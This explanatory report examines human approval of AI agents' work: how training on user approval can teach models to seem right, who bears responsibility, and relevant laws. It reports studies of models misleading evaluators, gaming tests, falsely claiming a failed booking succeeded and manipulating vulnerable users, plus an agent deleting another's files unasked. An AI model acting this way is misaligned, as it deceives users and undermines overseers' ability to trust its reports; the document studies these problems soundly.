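DRIFT worked nearly as well when the model wrote its new replies without seeing the complaint, so the useful part was apparently the bad reply, as an example of what to avoid. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that the content of complaints doesn't always help. In safety tests, DRIFT didn't make the models more toxic or easier to trick into harmful answers, but those tests don't measure whether a model makes false claims to please people. Both studies trained chatbots, so they don't show how well the methods would work for agents.

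### Why rewarding approval can reward seeming right

Users can be satisfied with wrong results, as earlier experiments showed, and training on their approval can make this more common. As before, r is the share of results that are right, and a and b are the shares of right and wrong results that people accept. Then

**approval rate = r·a + (1 − r)·b**

Training can raise this rate either by making more results right, which increases r, or by making wrong results more convincing, which increases b, and the reward is the same in both cases.

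Suppose 70 per cent of an agent's results are right (r = 0.7), and people accept right and wrong results at the rates found with the HANSEL experiment's ordinary interface (a = 0.893, b = 0.393). They then accept 74 per cent of all results. If wrong results become more convincing and b rises to 0.6, people accept 81 per cent, although no result has improved. The share of accepted results that are right falls from 84 to 78 per cent. To reach the same acceptance rate with b still at 0.393, the agent would have to raise its share of right results from 70 to 82 per cent.

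Training follows whichever route is easier to find. On a hard task, writing a confident explanation may be much easier than getting the answer right. This can happen without any intent on the model's part, because training strengthens whatever behavior earned approval before. The argument is much weaker where people catch nearly every error, because b then stays close to zero.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the argument on people. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and earned more for correct judgments. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. The researchers trained the question-answering model with two rewards, one based on people's general preferences between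 chatbots and the other on judgments of this task.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | From 40.8% to 48.2% | From 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgments | +6.0 points | From 42.9% to 58.5% | From 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | From 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

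The correctness of the models' output barely changed. The question-answering model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests while failing others. These were small models, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors, but many users also check results in a hurry.

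*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied a case closer to agents' work, in which a chatbot tried to book tickets but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to respond badly when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training on their feedback, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded. At other times it ignored the failure and asked for more details, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

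In another experiment, the chatbot gave advice on personal problems, and only some users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when just 2 per cent of users did so, it learned to recognise them from their background and treat the rest normally. An average over all users could easily hide this difference in treatment. Adding safety examples to the training, or having a language model filter out bad conversations, helped in some settings and led to subtler manipulation in others.

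Williams and colleagues deliberately simulated users who could be gamed, so the experiments don't show how often this happens in practice. They do show that ordinary training can produce such behaviour within a few rounds, even in a model that has already had safety training.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A less extreme version of the problem reached the public on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

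The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed memory and used newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift. It called this an early assessment and did not isolate the effect of the ratings. It also reported that a user's stored memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, so saving feedback in memory doesn't entirely avoid the problem.

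Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked the model and OpenAI released it. The trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had become too good at getting a thumbs-up. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

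In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later, it said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and that behaviour problems could now block a release even if user trials went well. Both statements came too soon after the withdrawal to show whether these measures worked.

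Later evidence on other companies' models is mixed. In Bui's experiments, described earlier, the newest Gemini model gave in to mistaken criticism less often than older ones. But Smyth and colleagues found in 2026 that agents from several companies misled users about most of their incomplete reviews. Neither study shows how much training on approval contributed to these behaviors.

### What to reward instead

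One remedy is to reward agents only for verified outcomes, such as a booking that exists or a program that passes its tests, so that a convincing but wrong result gets no reward.

But a check can be too narrow. For programming, Wen and colleagues used the two simplest tests for each problem as a stand-in for human approval, because evaluators mostly wrote simple tests. The model learned to pass those two tests without getting better at the full set, which averaged 34 tests per problem. A supplier recommendation has no complete set of tests. Software can verify the prices and delivery dates, but someone still has to judge whether the advice suits the firm.

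Delaying ratings gives people time to find out what they accepted. A traveller who waits until the airport to rate a booking will know whether it exists, so they won't reward an agent that invented it. Liang and colleagues collect feedback after the agent has acted for a similar reason, and they cite earlier work that proposed a related remedy, hindsight simulation. In the web tasks discussed earlier, simulated users' ratings were also a better indicator of success after the users had seen what had changed on the site.

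But the delay has to be long enough for the harm to appear. In another experiment by Williams and colleagues, users decided whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave their delayed ratings after a pleasant first experience. The chatbot learned to encourage them. The researchers call this setup unrealistic, but real harms can also take years to show. With long delays, however, fewer people will answer, and a problem such as a late delivery may be the supplier's fault rather than that of the agent that chose the supplier.

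A company can also use feedback to find problems rather than to reward the agent. If several users complain about missing delivery charges, developers can find out why the agent leaves them out, add a test for it, and train on comparisons they have verified. Charming the raters then earns the agent no reward, because developers use the ratings only to decide what to investigate. The results from Liu and colleagues suggest that this doesn't automatically produce a better model, although their new replies came from another language model and nobody had verified them.

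Complaints are useful for diagnosis because they usually mean that something went wrong. But users who don't notice an error won't complain, such as a manager who never learns that supplier C was cheaper. Developers therefore also need to check a random sample of the results that users were happy with.

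## Whether the person who approved can fairly be held responsible

Suppose the manager approves an order that turns out to be wrong, and the owner of the mail-order firm wants to know who is responsible. The manager's name is on the approval record, so the owner may look no further. The owner can reasonably ask the manager to explain the order, but whether it is fair to blame the manager depends on what the manager could have known and done before approving it.

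### The argument that approval transfers responsibility

The case against the manager has three premises:

1. The manager knew what the agent proposed to do.
2. The manager could have refused.
3. The manager agreed.

On this argument, responsibility for the order has passed from the agent and the people behind it to the manager. Printers use similar reasoning when they hold a couple responsible for a misspelt name on a wedding invitation after the couple have approved the proof.

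Suppose first that the order form shows 20,000 boxes instead of 2,000. If the manager read the form, all three premises are true. If the manager didn't read it, the first premise is strictly false, but not having read it is a poor excuse, because reading one number takes seconds and the purpose of the request was to have someone read it. The excuse is better if this was the 120th request of the day and the owner had decided that the manager should answer them all.

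Now suppose the form is correct, but the agent's closing report is false. The agent claims to have compared all three quotes, but it never opened supplier C's, which was $200 lower than B's. The manager knew that the order would go to B, but not that the comparison was incomplete. The manager could have refused with one click, but the report gave no reason to. The manager also agreed only because of the report, and we don't usually hold people fully to an agreement based on false information from the other side.

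The manager could still have looked in the trace for C's quote. Agents often claim to have done a complete review when they haven't, and a manager who knows this has some reason to check, especially before a large order. But the company that makes the agent can know this too, and is in a much better position to do something about it.

In a third version, the agent opens every quote and reports honestly, but it applies the wrong quantity discount to C's price list. The lists are attached, so the manager has all the information needed to find the mistake. Finding it would mean recalculating the three totals, which takes 20 minutes and is the job the manager gave to the agent. All three premises are true of the order, but the manager didn't know about the mistake. The manager knowingly accepted only the risk that the agent had miscalculated, which is reasonable if a mistake might cost $40 but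 careless if it might cost $40,000.

### The decision to approve and the agent's error

The manager is responsible for the decision to approve the order, given the information on the screen and the time available. The agent's error is a separate matter, because it happened before the manager saw the order and would have been an error even if the manager had caught it.

An agent can't compensate anyone or lose its job, so responsibility for its error has to lie with people. The developers may have known how often the agent misreads price lists. The owner chose to use it and decided how many orders the manager has to check. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who study how people assign fault for harm involving AI, discuss a comparison with employment. An employer is generally responsible for mistakes that employees make at work, and a company that deploys an AI system could similarly be responsible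 for the system's mistakes.

The transfer argument also assumes that if the manager is responsible, someone else must be less so, but blame isn't a fixed amount that people have to divide. If the printer misspelt a name that the couple had supplied correctly, the printer was careless in setting the type and the couple were careless in approving the proof, but the couple's carelessness doesn't reduce the printer's blame. Money is different because the firm loses the $400 only once, so whatever the manager pays, nobody else has to.

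Others are sometimes less responsible after an approval, but for a reason other than the approval itself. If the agent reports that it couldn't open C's quote and the manager orders from B anyway, the developers are less to blame because the agent gave an accurate warning. If the manager changes the quantity to 20,000, that mistake is the manager's own. In the case of the false report, the agent gave no accurate warning and the manager introduced no mistake, so the developers are as responsible as they were before the manager approved.

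People don't always judge each party's responsibility separately. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, after which the system decided to hack bank accounts. They rated each party on its own scale from 0 to 100, so blaming one more didn't require blaming another less. They still rated the user as less responsible when the story also included a developer who had skipped security tests, even though this version said that the user had left the system unsupervised. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed.

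### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, people may blame whoever was closest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examined well-known accidents with complex automated systems and the press coverage that followed. Her cases include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an Air France airliner. She calls it a "moral crumple zone" when people wrongly assign responsibility to a human who had limited control over an automated system.

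A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that in a moral crumple zone the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system. This can happen whether or not anyone plans it.

Shared control is complicated in practice because several people and systems each have part of it, according to *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, a University of Miami School of Law summary of one of her talks. Companies often reassure people with a simpler account, promising to keep a "human in the loop" who can always overrule the machine.

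An approver can have even less control than a pilot, who can fly the plane by hand, because the manager sees only a form and two buttons. Approval records also make it easy to blame the wrong person. They show who approved the result and when, but the firm has no record of the developers' decision to release an agent that misreads discounts.

The term doesn't fit every approver who gets blamed, though. A manager who had time to read the form and missed 20,000 boxes had control over that error, so the blame isn't misplaced. The manager who received the false report is a much better example.

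### Green's criticism of human-oversight policies

Elish describes what happens after accidents, whereas Ben Green criticises rules that set up this situation in advance. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys about 40 such policies. Green found that people seem unable to do the required oversight, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable and help vendors and government agencies avoid accountability for the harm.

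The policies often address a real worry, since an official may notice that an algorithm has treated someone unfairly. Green objects that policymakers assume officials will do this without checking whether they do. In *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm*, Green and Kak (2021) also point out the irony of having people oversee algorithms that were supposed to make up for human shortcomings. If the owner bought the agent because the manager kept choosing expensive suppliers, the manager is an odd choice to check its recommendations.

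Green proposes that institutions take over much of this burden. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

The demand for evidence also applies to a mail-order firm, though the firm doesn't need a public vote on its purchasing software. Before relying on the manager as a safeguard, the owner could test the manager with planted orders, as described earlier. Green wrote about government algorithms, and an order form is probably easier to check than many of their outputs. But people often accepted wrong results in the experiments on agents' finished work, so his doubts seem relevant here too.

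### What a named approver adds

Defenders of approval can reply that without a named approver, perhaps nobody will answer for the order. The developers can point out that their software only made a proposal, and the owner can say that the software chose the supplier. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Naming the manager means someone has to explain what happened, and gives the manager a reason to check the order before approving it.

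The claim about incentives is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. As described earlier, higher stakes can make people put more effort into checking, but evaluators who earned more for correct judgments still made many mistakes when they had little time.

The incentive also affects the developers. If approval transferred all responsibility, a company could protect itself by adding another approval prompt, which is much cheaper than making the agent read discounts correctly. The company would have less reason to fix an error that it could prevent for all its customers at once.

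Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) write in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* that holding the human responsible can prevent a responsibility gap, but can also lead to unfair blame and keep an organisation from learning what went wrong. An owner who reprimands the manager for the wrong discount may never report the error to the developers.

### Time, information, skill and authority

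The case for holding the approver responsible is strongest when they are able to do the job. According to *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), philosophers usually hold a person morally responsible only if the person contributed to the outcome and understood the situation well enough. For an approver, these two conditions amount to four practical requirements.

The approver needs enough time. If the manager approves 20 orders a day and redoing each comparison takes 20 minutes, checking them all properly would take 6 hours and 40 minutes. If the owner allows one hour, the manager has three minutes per order. That's enough to read the quantity and address, but not to recalculate the discounts. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports that Green made a similar point about people who review many cases on a tight schedule.

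The approver needs access to accurate information before deciding, including what the agent didn't check. The false report doesn't meet this requirement, even if the correct facts are somewhere in a long trace.

**Skill** means being able to recognise the error. If the manager can't judge whether single-wall boxes are strong enough, the owner could have a warehouse worker approve that part of the order.

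**Authority** means that the manager can refuse approval without being punished and has another option. If the owner complains about every delayed order, the manager has a reject button but isn't really free to use it.

These requirements have to be met for the particular error, not just for the job in general. With three minutes per order, the manager can fairly be blamed for missing the 20,000 boxes but not the wrong discount, even if both mistakes are in the same order. When the manager had no chance to find the error, the next question is who arranged the work that way. But a manager who knows that three minutes is too short, and keeps approving expensive orders anyway, is still responsible for not telling the owner.

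Ordinary judgments of fault partly follow the same criteria. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, participants judged whether each party should have prevented an accidental harm and whether it could have. When both parties had contributed to the harm but one met more of these conditions, that party received at least as much fault as the other in 84 per cent of 381 comparisons. Randomly reassigning the shares of fault would have produced this result in about 58 per cent. But parties that met the same conditions often received quite different shares, so these conditions explain only part of how people assign fault.

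### When there is only one option to approve

Faas and colleagues tested how the number of available choices affects an overseer's sense of responsibility. They had 274 people watch ten short videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each video, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose an action. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI system greyed out those it classified as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants had six, four, two or one action available, and they could also reject all of them.

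In the last video, the drone crashed whatever the participant did. Participants then rated their own responsibility on a seven-point scale. Those with one available action felt less responsible than each of the groups with two, four or six actions, which did not differ significantly from one another. Participants with one action also felt they had less influence on the outcome and knew less about the situation.

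In this experiment, restricting people to a single option made the drone safer but also made them feel less responsible. They made better decisions because the AI always left the correct action available in the first nine videos. Restricting people to two or four options didn't measurably improve their decisions or make them feel less responsible.

An approval gate with only "approve" and "reject" is quite similar to the single-option version. But in the study, rejecting every action couldn't save the drone, and participants did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, whereas a manager who rejects an order can telephone another supplier if there's still time. Being able to edit the order gives the manager another choice. Faas and colleagues warn designers against "pseudo-choices", options that can't prevent the harm, and a reject button can become one if the firm will run out of boxes tomorrow.

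Feeling responsible is also different from being responsible. In the experiment, nobody could have prevented the last crash, but participants who had several options still felt more responsible than those who had one. An interface with many options could therefore make approvers blame themselves for errors they couldn't have prevented. The experiment doesn't show whether overseers who feel responsible check more carefully.

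It's less clear whether the restriction changed how responsible people thought the AI was. The paper's abstract reports no change, but the results include a significant difference between the single-option and six-option groups. Participants were also not trained drone operators, and no real drone was at risk.

### Where people put the blame

None of the four experiments discussed here examined users who accepted an agent's final output. The drone study comes closest to testing approval of an action. In the other three, people judged stories in which a human and an AI system both contributed to harm.

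Nyilasy and colleagues ran four studies with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about a bank employee who assessed loan applications with either an AI system or a colleague. The bank then found that the team had made a mistake, but didn't say which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100, with higher numbers assigning more to the employee. In some versions, participants imagined themselves as the employee.

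| Study and number of participants | Mistake | Employee judged | Share when teamed with AI | Share when teamed with a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302) | Discriminatory loan limits | Oneself | 48 | 41 |
| 2 (602) | Loans too large for the clients | Someone else | 65 | 51 |
| 2 (same study) | Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 65 | 54 |
| 3 (296) | Loans too large for the clients | Oneself | 59 | 48 |
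| 4 (601) | Discriminatory loan limits | Oneself | 56 | 45 |
| 4 (same study) | Discriminatory loan limits | Someone else | 64 | 55 |

In every comparison, people gave the employee a larger share when the other team member was an AI system. They did so even when judging themselves, when they could have blamed the machine. In the first study, though, they gave themselves slightly less than half.

The likely reason is that people saw the AI as having less freedom to decide. In the second study, differences in perceived autonomy accounted statistically for about 5 of the 12 points by which the employee's share rose. Differences in how much of a mind people thought the AI had didn't explain the effect. People may therefore hold approvers more responsible, since a person with the power to refuse looks like the one who was free to decide. Nyilasy and colleagues didn't test this, but they list approval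 requirements as a topic for future research.

All the studies were about bank loans, and none were preregistered, meaning the researchers hadn't publicly committed to their analysis in advance. The scale also forced people to choose between the two team members, so they couldn't answer that the bank or the AI's developer was mainly responsible.

Carro and Lagnado avoided this by giving each party its own scale. In their third study, 160 participants read the bank-hacking story with the roles reversed, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking. The researchers compared the answers with those of earlier participants who had read the original version. The table shows average blame.

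| What happened | Human instructs, AI hacks | AI instructs, human hacks |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction was to make money by hacking banks | Human 87, AI 47 | Human 87, AI 57 |
| The instruction was only to make money | Human 50, AI 74 | Human 94, AI 26 |

People blamed a human more than an AI for the same behaviour. A human who decided to hack banks received 94 points for blame, and an AI that did so received 74. But when a user had asked only for money and the AI chose the crime, people blamed the AI more than the user.

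An approver could fall between the two kinds of user. The manager sets a harmless goal, such as buying boxes, but also sees and agrees to the method. If people think of the manager as having chosen the method too, they may judge the manager much more harshly. None of the stories included such an approval, so this is a guess. The original and reversed versions also used separately recruited participants, with average ages of about 38 and 45, so the role reversal may not explain all of the difference between the two versions' results.

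In court, jurors can't assign a share of fault to the AI, because it isn't a legal person. Nguyen and colleagues examined who gets that share instead. They had 199 people in the United States act as jurors, each judging two of four cases. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that offered it (the deployer). They were then told that the AI couldn't bear legal fault and asked to divide the fault again.

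Of the 190 participants whose answers in both cases passed an attention check, 36 per cent had given the AI some fault in at least one case. This happened in 97 individual judgments. One participant's answers show how the share can move:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the deployer took over the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
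| If all the other shares grew in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The participant's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

In 71 of the 97 judgments, at least part of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim instead of the deployer. Many participants simply increased everyone's share in proportion. The user or victim received more than a proportional increase in 26 of the 95 cases where the researchers could calculate this, and the user did in 16 of those 26. No comparison group reconsidered its answers without having to remove the AI, so some participants may just have changed their minds. Participants also decided alone, whereas real jurors discuss a case together.

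In one of the cases, a restaurant owner asks an agent to fix his slow website and gives it the password to a server he shares with a neighbour. Without asking for approval, the agent deletes old files to free up space, and most of them belong to the neighbour's shop. Participants read that the AI company could easily have built in a request for consent before deletion. The company would then have taken the precaution it neglected, and the restaurant owner's approval would be on record. But if the request had shown only a command to delete old files, he would have learned nothing about his neighbour's data.

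## What approval changes in law, contracts and workplace rules

When an agent's mistake injures someone or costs them money, the name on the approval record doesn't by itself determine who has to pay. A court may also consider how carefully the user checked the result, how the employer organised the checking, and whether the provider's software was defective. The provider is the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work, such as the mail-order firm.

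Suppose the manager approves an order for 2,000 single-wall boxes. The firm packs a 25-kilogram stove part in one of them, the bottom tears, and the part breaks a customer's foot. The customer claims $50,000.

### The user, and the defence that AB 316 rules out

In California, the firm cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent chose the boxes by itself. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. They may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026.

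The defence had little success even before that. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), which analyses an earlier version of the bill, gives no example of a defendant who won with this defence, but describes one who tried it. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the passenger 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees.

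Even under AB 316, the customer has to show that the firm failed to take ordinary care and that this caused the injury, as California's general negligence rule requires. Business groups had worried that the bill would keep out evidence on these points. According to the California Legislature's later analysis, *AB 316*, Senate amendments in September 2025 addressed the bill's effect on other defences and evidence. The final law expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

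For the torn box, the firm could dispute causation by arguing that a courier had left it in the rain, so a double-wall box would have torn too. It could also say that nobody could have foreseen the accident, or that the supplier had overstated the box's strength and should share the blame.

The manager's approval could help either side. If the request included "single-wall, maximum 15 kg", the record supports the customer, because it shows that the firm had the weight limit on the screen and went ahead. If the request contained only "Order boxes from supplier B", the record is much weaker evidence that the manager was careless. The customer could then ask why the firm had the manager approve packaging without showing how strong it was.

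The approval record helps the company if it shows a real check, for instance that the manager had the warehouse test a sample with a heavy load. It would help little if it showed that the manager approved the request three seconds after it appeared. The law firm Baker Botts lists evidence of human oversight, test results and monitoring logs among the documents that can help a company show reasonable care.

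If the customer also sues the agent's developer, the developer can present the approval as evidence of the firm's fault. The customer could reply that the developer should have foreseen a hurried approval. AB 316 rules out neither argument, and the mock jurors discussed earlier divided fault too inconsistently to predict which would succeed. Suppose a jury assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the firm, 30 per cent to the developer and 10 per cent to the customer, who had lifted the box by its flaps. The customer's 10 per cent share then reduces the award from $50,000 to $45,000.

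The customer would normally sue the firm that employs the manager, not the manager. The same is true of other harms. According to LCW's *AB 316 Defendant in a Civil Lawsuit Cannot Shift Liability to AI*, a law firm's summary, employers may be liable if an AI tool discriminates against employees or applicants. If a manager approves a discriminatory shortlist, the employer has to explain the manager's decision as well as the tool's.

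Other states have chosen different rules. A Texas law that took effect on the same day puts more emphasis on intentional misconduct, according to Baker Botts.

### What an employer has to provide for its overseers

AB 316 matters once someone has sued, whereas the EU's AI Act sets requirements that providers and deployers must meet in advance. Its strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems, which would include an agent that ranks job applicants for the firm but probably not one that orders boxes.

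The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

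The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and tell workers before using it in the workplace. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

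These duties fall on the organisation, so an employer can't meet them just by putting an employee's name on a form, though some seem to try. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy specialists' professional association IAPP, warns that teams often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart can show that the manager is in charge of recruitment, but not that the manager knows how the agent ranks applicants or has time to read their applications.

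The Act doesn't specify how much time an overseer needs or how many errors they should catch, and for most systems it doesn't require a person to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately, though the law can waive this for purposes such as policing and border control.

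Making overseers aware of automation bias may also achieve little. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. The survey of developers described earlier partly supports this criticism, since those who knew of incidents with agents did not review actions more closely.

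Neither article applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union postponed both through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

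### When a human's formal decision doesn't count

European data protection law already limits what an employer can achieve by having someone confirm an automated result. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a case in which one company ran the automated process and someone else made the final decision.

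SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

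The Court disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

The Court's main concern was that applicants could otherwise be left without an explanation of their score. If only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how it had arrived at the score. The bank would have to explain it, but generally couldn't because it didn't have the information.

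As a result, a company may produce such a score only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the applicant has explicitly consented. A bank employee's approval can't replace that consent. Where the company relies on the contract or on consent, applicants can contest the decision, give their own view and demand that a person intervene.

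The ruling depends heavily on how the bank used the score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, points out that the Court relied on the German court's description of what happened after a low score. If bank staff had regularly investigated low scores and granted many of the loans anyway, the score might not have counted as a decision.

The reasoning in the SCHUFA ruling could also apply to an agent that ranks 200 job applicants. If a manager rejects the bottom 150 without opening their applications, an applicant could argue that the agent's ranking was the real decision. But SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, so a court would have to decide how far the ruling extends to a firm that uses its own agent. A high approval rate alone wouldn't settle whether the agent's ranking was the real decision.

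The ruling doesn't affect the choice of supplier B, because Article 22 protects people against decisions about them. The ruling also doesn't determine who owes compensation when an agent causes an injury.

### When the provider may have to pay

In the EU, the customer with the broken foot may be able to claim against the agent's maker without proving that anyone was careless. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers harm to people from defective products. Software now counts as a product, even when it is part of something else, according to *New directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

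The customer would have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. This could be difficult when the product is a purchasing agent. If the agent misread a weight limit of 15 kilograms as 50, the customer could argue that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. But if nobody told the agent what would go in the boxes, its recommendation may have been reasonable.

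If the agent was defective, the manager's approval doesn't reduce what the agent's maker owes the customer, because under the directive a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't lower the maker's liability. National law may let the maker recover some of the money from the firm. But a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault. For example, someone who ignores a clear warning and approves a home agent's request to switch off a boiler's safety device could lose some or all of their claim.

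The firm can't use the directive to recover $400 for a wrong order, because only individuals, not companies, can claim under it. They can claim for personal injury and, as Cuatrecasas notes, for damage to property they use both privately and for work. A business with a financial loss has to rely on its contract with the provider or on other national law.

The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The directive originally said "after 9 December", but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May, so a product first sold on 9 December is now covered. Some older summaries, including the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, give the uncorrected date.

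### Singapore's voluntary framework

In January 2026, Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) launched a guidance framework specifically for organisations that use agents. According to the ministry's summary, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), organisations should limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and define "significant checkpoints" at which a person has to approve. They should also test their agents and train the people who use them.

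The framework recommends checkpoints for high-stakes and irreversible actions, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data. It advises organisations to keep approval requests short and provide context, since approvers can't make much use of a long log. It also recommends auditing whether human oversight is working. For the mail-order firm, this would mean showing the manager the weight limit beside the order and checking from time to time whether they notice unsuitable boxes.

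An organisation that follows this advice is still accountable for its agents. The ministry stresses that humans are ultimately accountable, and warns that people may trust an agent too much because it has been reliable before.

The government updated the framework on 20 May 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the new version has case studies from organisations and covers automation bias, agents from outside suppliers and systems with several agents. Rajah & Tann, a law firm that contributed to the update, calls it version 1.5 in *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*.

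The framework is voluntary, so a firm won't be fined for ignoring it. But a customer can make its recommendations binding on a supplier by writing them into a contract.

### What contracts can settle

A contract can divide a loss between the firm and its provider, but it doesn't bind the injured customer, who never signed it. Under the Product Liability Directive, a company can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person.

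Providers' terms often make users responsible for checking output. In 2025, OpenAI's terms of use required users to evaluate output for accuracy, with "human review as appropriate", before they used or shared it. A firm that agreed to this and then sent out an unchecked recommendation would have a weaker complaint against OpenAI, and the clause wouldn't protect it from its own customers' complaints.

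Two other contract clauses, indemnities and limitations of liability, can matter more than the approval. In an indemnity, one party promises to cover certain losses or claims that the other faces. A limitation of liability caps what a party has to pay. Suppose the firm pays $600 a year for its agent and the contract caps the provider's liability at one year's fees. If the cap is valid, the firm could recover only $600 under the contract for a $40,000 loss, even if the provider was entirely at fault. Baker Botts suggests that companies review both kinds of clause, because AB 316 prevents them from blaming an AI system's autonomy even if they know little about how the system works.

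The firm also has a contract with supplier B. If the order form said 20,000 boxes, supplier B received an order in the firm's name and could not have known that the manager meant 2,000. Contract law differs between countries, but the firm will often have to pay unless the supplier should have noticed the mistake. A regular customer who suddenly orders ten times the usual amount might have a better argument than a new customer.

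### Signed mandates for purchases

A seller who deals with an agent may want proof that a person authorised the purchase. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide that proof. The protocol records the buyer's authorisation in mandates, which are cryptographically signed digital documents. The buyer's device creates the signature with a secret key, and others can check it with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the document.

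In the version Google announced, a manager who is present when the agent finds the boxes signs a cart mandate, which fixes the items and the price. If the manager is away, they sign an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as "2,000 double-wall boxes, for no more than $1,300, by Friday". The agent can then buy boxes that meet the conditions without asking again. A separate payment mandate shows the bank and the card network that an agent was involved.

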